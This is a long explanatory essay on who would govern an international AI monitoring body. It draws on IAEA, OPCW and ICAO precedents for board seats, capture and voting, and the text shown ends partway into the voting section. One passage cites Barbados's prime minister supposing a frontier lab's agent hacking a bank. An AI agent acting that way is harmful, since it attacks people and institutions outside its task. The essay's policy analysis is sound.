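# Who Would Govern an International AI Monitoring Body, and How Its Capture Could Be Prevented

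## What the board of a monitoring body decides, and what it means to capture one

An international AI monitoring body would check whether states or companies keep agreed rules on artificial intelligence, a task arms-control specialists call verification. No such body exists as of December 2026, though leaders from 20 countries asked United Nations member states in September to explore creating one. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable current models, which a few companies and institutes build. These developers are the frontier labs, and the states with jurisdiction over them, chiefly the United States and China, are the frontier states. All other countries are non-frontier states, including the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies supply chips or the machines that make them.

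The people who govern a monitoring body decide what its inspectors look for, where they may go and what happens after they find something. A government that expects a rival to control those decisions has good reason to stay out, and a body without the United States or China would have much less to inspect. The question of who governs therefore arises before the body starts work.

Monitoring is only one of the jobs that people have proposed for an international AI institution. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight. Four concern science and access: supporting safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and distributing it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper sketches four institutions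 to do these jobs. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together. The only monitoring body of the four would be an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards, support their adoption and possibly monitor compliance.

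Monitoring can be light or heavy. Ho and colleagues put self-reporting at the light end, as in the Paris Agreement on climate. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, goes further and checks whether countries have adopted adequate regulations. At the heavy end, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits nuclear sites. A board that can send inspectors into data centres is much more worth capturing than one that only receives governments' reports about themselves.

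Researchers have mapped these functions far more thoroughly than how the institutions that would perform them should be governed. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 49 proposals for new bodies under seven models. Its open questions include whether members should decide by consensus or by majority and how they should update the mandate. Ho and colleagues also left unclear what processes would make their Governance Organization both legitimate and effective.

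### Plenary, board and secretariat

International organisations that employ inspectors usually divide their work among three organs. The plenary, in which every member state has one vote, commonly meets once a year. It adopts the budget and elects some or all members of the board. The board is a smaller group of states that governs between plenaries. The IAEA's board has 35 members, some of which hold their seats because of their standing in nuclear technology, and the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 41. The secretariat is the permanent staff, including inspectors, led by a director-general. Staff may not take instructions from their home governments.

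Disputed cases fall to the board because the plenary is too large and meets too seldom to handle them. The secretariat has the facts but lacks the standing to declare a sovereign state in breach of a treaty.

Suppose a treaty requires governments to declare every training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computing. A training run is the process in which a developer produces a model by passing data through thousands of chips, often for weeks or months. An inspector visits a data centre and finds ten weeks of heavy chip use that nobody declared. The operator replies that the chips were serving customers and trained nothing. The inspector can test that answer only if the access rules, which the board approved long before, allow it. Under managed access, for instance, the operator may protect its secrets as long as it still shows that it complies.

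The inspector's report goes to the secretariat, where analysts compare it with other evidence, such as chip sales, satellite images or intelligence from member states, and ask the government concerned for an explanation. They may conclude that somebody made a clerical mistake, that the two sides read the definition of a training run differently, or that the operator hid the run. The director-general chooses when to inform the board and how to word the finding. He or she might use either "the secretariat could not confirm the operator's account" or "the state failed to declare a training run" to describe the same logs, but only the second wording presents the board with a violation.

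The board can accept the explanation, ask for more information, order another visit or find a breach. Under the IAEA's statute, nuclear inspectors report non-compliance to the director-general, who must pass the report to the board. The board then calls on the state to put things right and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. In practice the board has considerable latitude over timing. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director-general, reported in June 2003 that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The board did not formally find non-compliance until September 2005, and it reported the matter to the Security Council only in February 2006. Much of the delay came from negotiations between Tehran and Britain, France and Germany, which is a defensible reason for it. After a delay that long in an AI case, the model in dispute would be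 outdated. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

Last, the members respond. The organisation itself can usually do little more than suspend a state's privileges, so enforcement depends mainly on what governments do individually or through the Security Council. Unlike Iran, the United States and China are permanent members of the Security Council and can veto any sanctions against themselves. Pressure on a frontier state would therefore have to come from other members' control of markets and supplies. Ho and colleagues suggested making access to AI technology or computing conditional on taking part, and restricting imports of AI from countries that the organisation has not certified, as states refuse flights from jurisdictions that fall short of aviation standards.

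The board's earlier, routine decisions may matter more than its verdict on whether a country has complied. The board typically approves inspection procedures, prepares the budget and has a large say in choosing the director-general. If it also sets the computing threshold above which the rules apply, it can exempt one country's labs years before any inspection by setting the threshold just above what they use.

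### The calls of autumn 2026

The most direct request for such a body came from Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched a joint statement on 21 September 2026. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website, asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region can obtain expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to start from existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together once AI capabilities pass agreed thresholds.

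The wording is cautious. Governments that "explore" an institution have not promised to found one, and "enable verification" could describe an inspectorate or an office that helps states check one another. Støre seems to have had something like an inspectorate in mind, since he compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews's *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres echoed the request for an institution in almost the same words on the day of the launch, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

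The official list at launch held 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Press counts vary, and the list remained open to other leaders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and named the major AI powers still missing: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Senior officials from the two frontier states, the United States and China, met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. An arrangement from those talks might have no board, since two parties can simply confront each other.

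France led a second text in November, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, as the first signatories. The companies committed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

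On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. At its close, Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight" (quoted in Arab News). Its elements include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can implement the measures (allAfrica, 2026). These elements could lead to an inspectorate, but need not. In his opening speech, Guterres spoke of strengthening national approaches through comparable assessments and common terminology, without assuming that one model suits everyone (summarised in WAM, 2026).

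The summit's outcome document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is mostly about money and capacity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that it urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Berliner Zeitung described it as a political appeal without firm financial pledges and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the one-year deadline.

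Neither the Call for Control nor the Bridgetown appeal settles who would sit on a board, how it would vote or who would pay for it. Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), pointed out that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. This vagueness means Germany and Kenya can sign the same text without first agreeing on which of them gets a seat, but competing interests will show in the dispute about seats. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, complained at Bridgetown that small states often have no chance to share their perspective on rules that affect them. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. Those countries would form a large majority in any plenary where each country has one vote.

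The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that the design of institutions is inseparable from the distribution of power, which is a reason not to treat the design of a monitoring body as a drafting exercise. He describes power over frontier AI as split between states, which control markets, infrastructure and strategic supplies, and a small number of companies, which decide what to build, how fast, and with what safeguards. Chesterman was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, and he recalls that when governments discussed the matter concretely in 2024 there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. The incidents of 2026 have made governments more willing to act, but it is less clear that they have changed who holds power.

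### Capture and ordinary influence

Capture here means lasting control of a body's decisions by one interest, against the purpose for which its members set it up. The idea comes from the study of domestic regulators. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), define regulatory capture as the process, or the result, of an industry repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, by its own intent and action. They thought scholars diagnosed capture too freely. They wanted anyone alleging it to say what the public interest requires, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and finally show that the industry worked for the change effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

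The definition needs two changes to fit an international body. First, a state or a group of states can capture the body, as an industry can. Second, the purpose set out in the treaty replaces the public interest, which helps because members have at least signed the treaty, though they will still disagree about what it means.

The definition permits a great deal of influence. Governments lobby, trade votes and lend experts to every international organisation, and a monitoring body that refused to listen to frontier labs would not understand what it was inspecting. In the case of the undeclared training run, suppose that American engineers show the board that the chips were serving customers, and the board closes the file. The engineers have influenced the board, and the body has worked as it should. But if American pressure leads the board to close every file on American labs, whatever the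 logs contain, the United States has captured it. An observer needs a series of suspicious decisions to distinguish capture from legitimate influence, and preferably a comparison with how the board treats similar conduct elsewhere. States that lose a vote will allege capture anyway, which is a reason to keep Carpenter and Moss's requirement for evidence of intent and action.

They also distinguish strong capture, which does so much harm that the public would be better off with no regulation or a different regulator, from weak capture, which reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. The difference matters to a government thinking of leaving a monitoring body, because a board that is somewhat soft on one state may still catch violations by all the others.

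A state can also control an international organisation by means other than votes. The political scientist Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that such organisations have two sets of rules. The formal rules, such as voting shares and procedures, govern ordinary business and give weaker members a real say. The informal rules let the most powerful state step in when it considers its vital interests at stake, through early access to information, private contact with management and influence over what reaches the board. Weaker members accept this because they want the powerful state inside, and it could manage without the organisation. In exchange, the powerful state accepts less formal power than it could demand and limits how often it intervenes. If it intervenes constantly, the others stop regarding the organisation as legitimate and the bargain fails.

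Stone's main evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States holds about a sixth of the votes. His earlier work on post-communist countries, *Lending Credibility* (2002), found that when borrowers broke their loan conditions, the Fund cut them off for shorter periods if they received more American aid, although no formal rule provided for this.

The theory makes it harder to say where capture begins. If the other members knowingly accept occasional American intervention in exchange for American membership, calling it capture seems too strong, at least until intervention becomes the norm. The theory also suggests that dividing board seats fairly will protect less than it appears to if the design ignores the secretariat's private dealings with powerful members. The bargain would be harder to sustain in an AI body than it was in the Fund for most of its history,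 because the two leading states would be rivals, and a private channel to the director-general that reassured Washington would alarm Beijing.

### Five routes to capture

A frontier state can capture the body by the means Stone describes, backed by the threat to leave. In 2002 the United States pressed OPCW members into dismissing their director-general, José Bustani, two years after they had re-elected him.

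A voting majority of other states can capture a monitoring body openly, through its formal rules. In 1982, a year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, a narrow majority at the IAEA's General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, and the United States walked out. One such vote is not capture, but it shows what a lasting majority could do with a plenary, and why a frontier state would hesitate to give the plenary much authority.

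Frontier labs hold no votes, but they have the expertise, the models and most of the people a secretariat would want to hire. They can also work through a government that regards its labs as a national asset. There is a precedent in shipping. Employees of the private Virginia company that runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry have represented the country at the International Maritime Organization.

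A funder can steer a body by paying only for the work it favours. For years polio eradication was the World Health Organization's largest programme, in good part because donors earmarked their money for it. The state that hosts the headquarters can apply cruder pressure by refusing visas. In 1988 the UN General Assembly moved a session to Geneva after the United States refused entry to Yasser Arafat.

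The body's own leaders can also distort its work, for their own benefit or the organisation's. The law firm WilmerHale reported in 2021 that World Bank leaders had pressed staff to improve China's place in a ranking of business regulation when the Bank wanted Chinese support for a capital increase. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time of the events, disputed the findings about her.

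These routes are often used together. The United States needed other members' votes to remove Bustani, and its share of the budget helped to win them. Defences against one route can also make another easier. Reserved seats for frontier states would protect them from a hostile majority, but would also help them shield their own labs. A director-general strong enough to resist governments is also harder to restrain.

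### Stolen technology and political misuse

Whoever controls a monitoring body could do harm in two different ways. One is by taking technology. Inspectors who check a training run may gain access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods or security arrangements, any of which a rival state or company would pay for. Ho and colleagues expected fear of losing such secrets to keep some states out of high-stakes agreements, and suggested information-security protocols and automated monitoring as partial solutions. This fear predates AI. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN commission inspecting Iraq's weapons to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

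The other harm is the pursuit of political ends outside the mandate, which can happen without anyone copying files. A majority might keep a case open against a frontier state to win trade concessions. A frontier state might press for thresholds that hold back a competitor's industry and describe them as safety measures.

Theft is fairly easy to recognise, and nobody defends it in public. Political misuse is harder to recognise because governments disagree in good faith about what an AI body is for. Mottley agreed at Bridgetown that a frontier lab should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. Participants there also proposed shared regional pools of computing power. These demands may be a small state's whole reason to join. But a frontier state that had agreed only to the inspection of large training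 runs could see it as an abuse of the mandate if the same demands reached the board through an inspection report. Whether it is one depends largely on the purpose the treaty gives the body, and none of the texts of autumn 2026 defines that purpose.

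## Dividing the seats between frontier and other states

If the plenary elected the whole board, non-frontier states would choose every member, because they would hold nearly all the votes. Naming the frontier states as permanent members in the treaty would guarantee their seats but give other states less reason to join. Governments that founded earlier inspectorates usually reserved some seats for the states that matter most in the field and let the plenary fill the rest. AI proposals most often borrow the IAEA's version of this arrangement.

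### How the IAEA fills 35 seats

Under Article VI of the IAEA's statute, the outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing uranium and other source materials. It does this at least 60 days before the annual General Conference of all members. If any of eight areas has none of the ten, the board also designates the most advanced member there. The areas are North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. In practice, none of the ten come from Latin America, Africa, or South East Asia and the Pacific, so the board designates 13 states in all.

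The General Conference elects the other 22. Five come from Latin America, four each from Western Europe and Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, and one each from the two remaining areas outside North America. Groups of areas share the last two seats, which diplomats call floating seats. Elected states serve two years, and those in the twenty area seats must then sit out a term. In September 2025 the conference elected eleven states, including Belgium, Jordan, Niger and Peru (IAEA, 2025). Designated states serve only one year, but the board can keep them on indefinitely by designating them again each year. They have one vote each, as elected states do.

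The statute does not define "most advanced". The outgoing board decides which states qualify, and its members include those with the most to lose from a change. Governments saw this problem before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the statute's negotiation written for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), records that Burma feared a monopoly and that Egypt wanted any state claiming nuclear superiority to prove it. India's delegate warned in 1956 of "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Belgium's delegate argued instead that uranium producers should sit on the board as of right, because there would be no agency without them.

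Belgium got much of what it wanted in the IAEA's original statute, which set aside two seats for Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal to share as producers of source materials. Belgium's uranium came from the Congo, which became independent in 1960, but Belgium stayed on the list until 1973, when an amendment abolished the category. Drafters of an AI treaty could easily repeat this mistake by naming states or rewarding a particular position in the chip industry.

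Annual designation has changed the membership very little. Mayhew's tables show that all ten states designated as most advanced in 1957 still held designated seats in 1973, and in 1969 the United States referred to "11 de facto permanent members". The best-known exception came in 1977, when the board gave the African seat to Egypt instead of South Africa. South Africa had a far more advanced nuclear programme, but most members opposed its apartheid government. A state with advanced technology can therefore still lose its designated seat if the rest of the board doesn't want it there.

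At first, elections did not protect the weaker states either. African and Middle Eastern governments believed they had an informal promise of two elected seats, but in 1957 Egypt won one and Morocco lost. The General Conference elected no African state in 1961 or 1962, even though in 1961 it had approved a larger board largely for Africa's benefit. As a stopgap, the board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some members called second-class membership. The problem eased only after 1963, when an amendment wrote three seats for Africa and the Middle East into the statute. Kenya or Barbados would have good reason to ask that an AI treaty reserve seats for their regions in its text.

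### Why the board has not grown since 1999

On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the board to 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected, but it has still not entered into force. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2001) sets two conditions for entry into force. Two-thirds of all members must accept the amendment under their own constitutional procedures. The board and the General Conference must also each approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list that assigns every member state to one of the eight areas.

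Acceptances have come slowly. The IAEA had 21 by July 2001, and by June 2025 it had 68 of the 120 it needed, according to its *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). Niger and Senegal have since accepted, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*, bringing the total to 70. At about two a year, the remaining 50 would take another 25 years. That estimate is optimistic because the target rises whenever the agency gains members, according to an IAEA leaflet.

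The United States, Russia, China and India have not accepted the amendment. All four already hold designated seats and would gain little from a larger board. But self-interest cannot fully explain this, because Britain, France, Canada and Japan also hold designated seats and accepted the amendment within two years. For many governments, acceptance is probably a low priority that requires a parliamentary vote.

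The list of areas may be the harder condition. Members that belong to no area cannot sit on the board, and there were 12 of them in September 2026, according to the VCDNP's summary of *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026). The best known is Israel, whose neighbours have long refused to have it in the Middle East and South Asia group. If all 35 board members vote, four can block the list. The South East Asia and Pacific group told the board in March 2026 that it was open to reform but wanted a solution by consensus, according to the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Restoration of Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2026).

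States were already arguing bitterly over the areas in 1999. According to the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1999), which reproduces the board's records, Argentina's delegate complained that the eight areas belonged to a world that no longer existed. By the last afternoon, the board was stuck on one floating seat that six areas wanted to share. South Africa's delegate said it would be a pity to fail over a sixth of a seat, and Australia's noted that nobody was offering to give up their share.

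An AI body would face this difficulty in a field that changes much faster than nuclear power. Its first distribution of seats could easily still be in force after the ranking of states behind it is out of date. The founders could put the seat formula in an annex that the plenary can amend without national ratification, but a frontier state would then have to trust the plenary not to take away its seat.

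### Elected boards and Russia's defeats

The OPCW also combines geography with capability, but its plenary elects the entire 41-member Executive Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each region has a quota of seats, some of which should as a rule go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in that region: three of Africa's nine seats, four of Asia's nine, one of Eastern Europe's five, three of the seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, and five of the ten for Western Europe and other states, including the United States. That makes 16 industry seats in total. The regional groups pick their candidates using published industrial data, though they may also consider "other regional factors". If a group puts forward more candidates than it has seats, the plenary votes. The 41st seat alternates between Asia and Latin America.

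The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air travel and audits how well states apply them. Every three years, its assembly elects a 36-member council in three classes. The first, usually of 11 states, is for the states most important in air transport. The second, usually of 12, is for other states that contribute most to facilities such as air traffic control. The third, usually of 13, fills gaps in geographical representation. Delegates use the classes to guide their votes, but no state has a right to a seat in any of them.

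Russia has lost seats under both systems. In October 2022, seven months after invading Ukraine, it failed to win re-election to the ICAO council in the class for leading aviation states, and it failed again in 2025. In November 2023 it lost the seat on the OPCW's Executive Council that it had held since the organisation began work in 1997, and it failed to regain it a year later. Other members voted on Russia's conduct, even though its aviation and chemical industries were large. Some of that conduct directly concerned the two organisations. For example, Russian airlines had kept hundreds of leased foreign aircraft, and Western governments blamed Russia for nerve-agent poisonings.

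Russia kept its seat on the IAEA board. In June, when the board designated members for 2026–27, the EU (2026) called it unacceptable that a designated member continued to violate Ukraine's territorial integrity, but acknowledged that the decision followed Article VI of the statute. Two-thirds of the world's governments might have refused to vote for Russia, but the statute does not put designated seats to a vote of all member states.

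These cases show that a plenary will vote a major power out of its seat when enough members are angry with it, even where the rules recognise capability. The state may still remain in the organisation, as Russia has in ICAO and the OPCW, which gives some support to open elections. But Russian airlines need ICAO's standards to fly abroad, and leaving the chemical weapons treaty would look like an admission of guilt. A frontier state would have fewer such reasons to stay in a new AI body, so the United States or China might leave if it lost its seat.

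The United States lost a comparable election in 2001, when it failed to keep the seat it had held on the UN Commission on Human Rights since 1947. The House of Representatives voted to withhold $244 million in overdue UN payments until the country regained its seat, and other members elected it again the following year. The dispute ended quietly, but the commission had no inspectors in American companies. A similar defeat in an AI body that did could lead Congress to question why American labs were still admitting inspectors.

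### What the AI proposals say about seats

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, borrow most directly from the IAEA. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as ICAO audits national aviation authorities. Domestic regulators would license and inspect the labs. Uncertified countries would face trade restrictions like those Ho and colleagues suggested. The states with the most advanced AI industries would have a greater say on the board, and representation would change as other states caught up. Non-frontier states would keep a voice.

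Trager and colleagues accept that giving powerful states extra influence reduces equity and legitimacy, but they think it can be worthwhile because those states might otherwise stay away. They also say that the IAEA's arrangement may not work for AI. The five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear powers, share an interest in preventing others from acquiring the bomb, which makes the IAEA easier to govern. Their interests diverge more on AI regulation, although all five want to prevent global catastrophes and to stop smaller actors from using AI to threaten them. Some governments might see monitoring as a chance to learn about rivals' companies. Certification reduces this danger because a board that judges national regulators needs to know less about individual models. Such a board could probably include more states than one that sends its own inspectors into data centres.

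In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) calls for an International AI Agency that would eventually audit data centres itself. He offers no formula for dividing seats on its board. Including all the main frontier states would reduce the risk that one undercuts the others on safety, but he thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to export controls and fears of Chinese espionage. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would deny large quantities of advanced chips to states that did not comply with the agency's safeguards.

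On such a board, the United States would be the only state with several leading labs, and the allies judging it would depend on it for their defence. The allies would have some leverage through the chip industry, but it would be awkward to use. China would remain outside and unmonitored. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, starts from the opposite premise and puts the United Nations at the centre.

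*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the export of sensitive goods. It finds that the IAEA and the OPCW both balance capability against geography, and suggests that a broad AI agreement could do the same, with permanent seats or extra power for the leading AI states. Among its other cases, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate export controls, decides everything by consensus and has no procedure for expelling anyone, so Russia can obstruct updates to the control lists as a member. The bilateral START treaties on nuclear arms avoided this gridlock, but inspections under the last of them stopped as relations between the United States and Russia collapsed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*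 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proposes starting with a council of just the United States and China and admitting others later.

None of these proposals includes a test for deciding which states are the most advanced.

### Four tests of "most advanced in AI"

A state might deserve a capability seat because it hosts leading labs, has a great deal of computing power, is essential to the chip industry, or has many people affected by AI. Which test is used largely determines which states get seats. The table applies these tests to six countries. The model counts are for 2024 and come from Stanford University's AI Index. The shares of computing power are May 2025 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, whose data cover only a minority of the world's AI chips.

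| State | Notable models, 2024 | Computing power for AI | Place in the chip supply chain | Population, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | About 75% of the capacity in Epoch AI's data | Designs the leading AI chips; makes key software and equipment | 347 million |
| China | 15 | About 15% | Makes its own AI chips, with older equipment | 1.42 billion |
| Netherlands | 0 | Small | ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines | 18 million |
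| South Korea | 1 | Modest, but with more than 260,000 Nvidia chips promised in late 2025 | Makes about four-fifths of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | 52 million |
| India | 0 | About 38,000 chips in a government programme in late 2025 | Many chip designers, little advanced production | 1.46 billion |
| Kenya | 0 | Very small | None of significance | 57 million |

Hosting leading labs is the test most closely tied to what the body would monitor, and only the United States and China clearly pass it. South Korea has a weak claim, and the other three have none. If the board needs ten capability seats, it must choose most of them from the many countries with one or two respectable developers each, and small differences in how it counts developers would decide which countries qualify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent, so Britain is a leading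 host if the board counts researchers and a minor one if it counts owners.

Installed computing power is easier to measure, at least in principle. Belgium made a similar suggestion at the IAEA in 1969, when it argued for counting installed nuclear generating capacity and fuel-cycle capability as well as general technological advancement. The United States and China come first again. Below them, the test favours governments with money and electricity, and South Korea could improve its position by taking delivery of the chips it has ordered. The Netherlands and Kenya do badly, as does India relative to its size. A Gulf state that lets an American company build a vast data centre on its territory might qualify for a seat without training any AI models itself. The test would also reward states for adding more of the computing power that the body is meant to monitor.

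Allocating seats by place in the supply chain produces a very different board. The Netherlands and South Korea gain most, along with Japan. China's claim weakens, although it refines most of the rare earths that chip-making equipment requires. India and Kenya get no seats. One practical argument for this test is that supplier states could cut off a country that broke the rules, whereas the body itself could not. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the chain, all in the United States or allied places. China would therefore see a class of supplier seats as a second American bloc. It could also argue that suppliers come and go, as Belgium's uranium seat shows.

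A population test would add India, which fails or scores very low on the other three tests, and would keep China and the United States. It would help Kenya less, since Nigeria, Ethiopia and Egypt each have about twice as many people or more. Kenya does better if "affected" is measured by use. In survey data that DataReportal published in 2025, 42 per cent of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT in the previous month, the highest share of any country surveyed. But a country can be affected by a technology without being advanced in it. Being affected is a reason to give Kenya a vote, though it has little to do with whether Kenya's absence would cripple inspections.

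A workable rule would probably combine tests. Suppose the treaty copied Article VI, ranked states by labs and computing power together, and added two seats for suppliers to share. The United States and China would in practice hold permanent seats. South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan would take turns in the supplier seats. India would have a good chance of a seat as the most advanced member in its area, though the United Arab Emirates could challenge it on computing power. Kenya would have to win an election. If the treaty kept the IAEA's quota for Africa and all 54 African states joined, Kenya could expect to serve about two years in every 25.

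Someone would also have to do the ranking. Labs treat the size of their training runs as a commercial secret, and governments have published no AI equivalent of the industrial statistics that the OPCW uses. An AI body could eventually collect the figures from members' declarations, but its first board would have to take office before those figures were available. At the IAEA, a preparatory commission designated the first members in 1957. The governments that controlled an equivalent commission for an AI body would have an advantage that could last as long as the IAEA's original list did.

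### Taiwan

Taiwan would rank near the top on the supply-chain test but has almost no chance of a seat in a body linked to the United Nations. Its largest company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Belfield suggests that a useful registry of such chips could begin with reports from just six companies, TSMC and five American firms.

The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem for more than fifty years. The government in Taipei joined the agency as the Republic of China and held the elected Far East seat in 1963. In December 1971, weeks after the General Assembly gave China's UN seat to Beijing, the IAEA's board recognised the People's Republic as China's only legitimate government. Taiwan lost its membership, but inspectors kept visiting its reactors under earlier agreements with Taipei and the United States, which supplied the nuclear fuel and technology.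 The agency calls its dealings with the authorities there non-governmental. Beijing joined in 1984, and an amendment approved that year raised the number of "most advanced" states from nine to ten to make room for China.

An AI body could copy this arrangement. Taiwan would accept inspections or supply chip records through an agreement that included the United States or a group of supplier states, and China would not have to treat Taiwan as a state. But Taiwan would carry the obligations of membership with no say over the rules, while China would sit on the board that made them. Taiwan accepted such terms in 1971 partly because it depended on American fuel. It has much more bargaining power over chips than it had over fuel, and more to fear from an inspector who studies how TSMC makes them.

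Two other arrangements would give Taiwan a voice. The first would follow the World Trade Organization, to which Taiwan belongs as a "separate customs territory", a status that China tolerated when both joined around the turn of 2002. But every WTO member sits on its General Council, so Taiwan did not have to be elected to a smaller board over China's objections. The second is an agency of American allies, which Belfield thinks more likely. It could give Taiwan a seat, but that would make it hard to bring China in later.

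### Keeping powerful states in without entrenching them

Supporters of capability seats can accept most of the complaints about fairness and still argue that the seats are necessary. A monitoring body without the United States or China would miss many of the training runs that matter, while giving those two secure seats would only make it less fair. Russia's position at the IAEA illustrates the benefit. Since September 2022, the agency has kept staff at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces control. The staff can work there only with Moscow's cooperation, and it probably helps that other states can't vote Russia off the agency's board when its conduct causes outrage.

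The same case makes opponents uneasy, because Russia sits on the board that oversees a mission to a plant it seized. In an AI body, such conflicts of interest would be normal. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, as Trager and colleagues note, IAEA inspectors verify the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, so the most powerful designated members spend most of their time judging other countries. An AI board's most important cases, however, would concern American and Chinese labs, and the states with guaranteed seats would be the ones under inspection. They would see drafts early, help choose the director-general and help set the computing threshold.

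The OPCW's record suggests that letting inspected states sit on the governing body is dangerous but survivable. The United States and Russia declared by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons, and both sat on the Executive Council while inspectors watched them destroy those stocks, which Russia finished doing in 2017 and the United States in 2023. But Russia was also on the council in 2018, when Britain accused it of using an undeclared nerve agent in Salisbury. Russia's seat did not prevent inspectors from checking what it had declared, but Russia had not declared everything.

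Rotation is one way to limit entrenchment, and it works tolerably well among near-equals. Argentina held Latin America's designated seat at the IAEA in 1963 while Brazil held an elected one, and by 1973 they had swapped. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands might share supplier seats in the same way. But the United States and China have no near-equals to rotate with. If either had to leave the board for two years, it would face inspections under decisions it had no part in making, which the guaranteed seat was meant to prevent.

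Periodic re-designation looks more promising, and Trager and colleagues rely on something like it. The IAEA's experience suggests that the interval matters less than who decides. Its board has re-designated members every year since 1957 with little effect, because incumbents were judging themselves and friendly states. An AI treaty could instead have the secretariat calculate a published measure every two or three years and require the board to follow the result. States would then have a motive to exaggerate their computing power, though inspectors who already count chips should be able to catch the worst exaggerations.

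Even a strict re-designation test would remove only states that had fallen behind. It would stop a middling power from keeping a seat for decades because it had one good lab in 2026, and a newcomer could replace that power without 120 ratifications. But the United States and China would keep their seats for as long as they remained the states most in need of monitoring, so any limit on what they do on the board has to come from the voting rules.

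## Counting votes: majorities, vetoes and double majorities

The power of a board seat depends on how many votes a decision needs. On the IAEA's 35-member board, a single state could block a decision if all members had to agree, but not if 18 votes were enough. A deadlock prevents an inspection only if the inspection needs the board's approval.

### Majorities, consensus and the single veto

Under a simple majority, more than half the votes pass a decision and half are enough to block it. The IAEA's board decides most questions this way, counting only members that vote for or against. Because twelve members abstained in the September 2005 vote on Iran, twelve votes would have been enough to find a breach.

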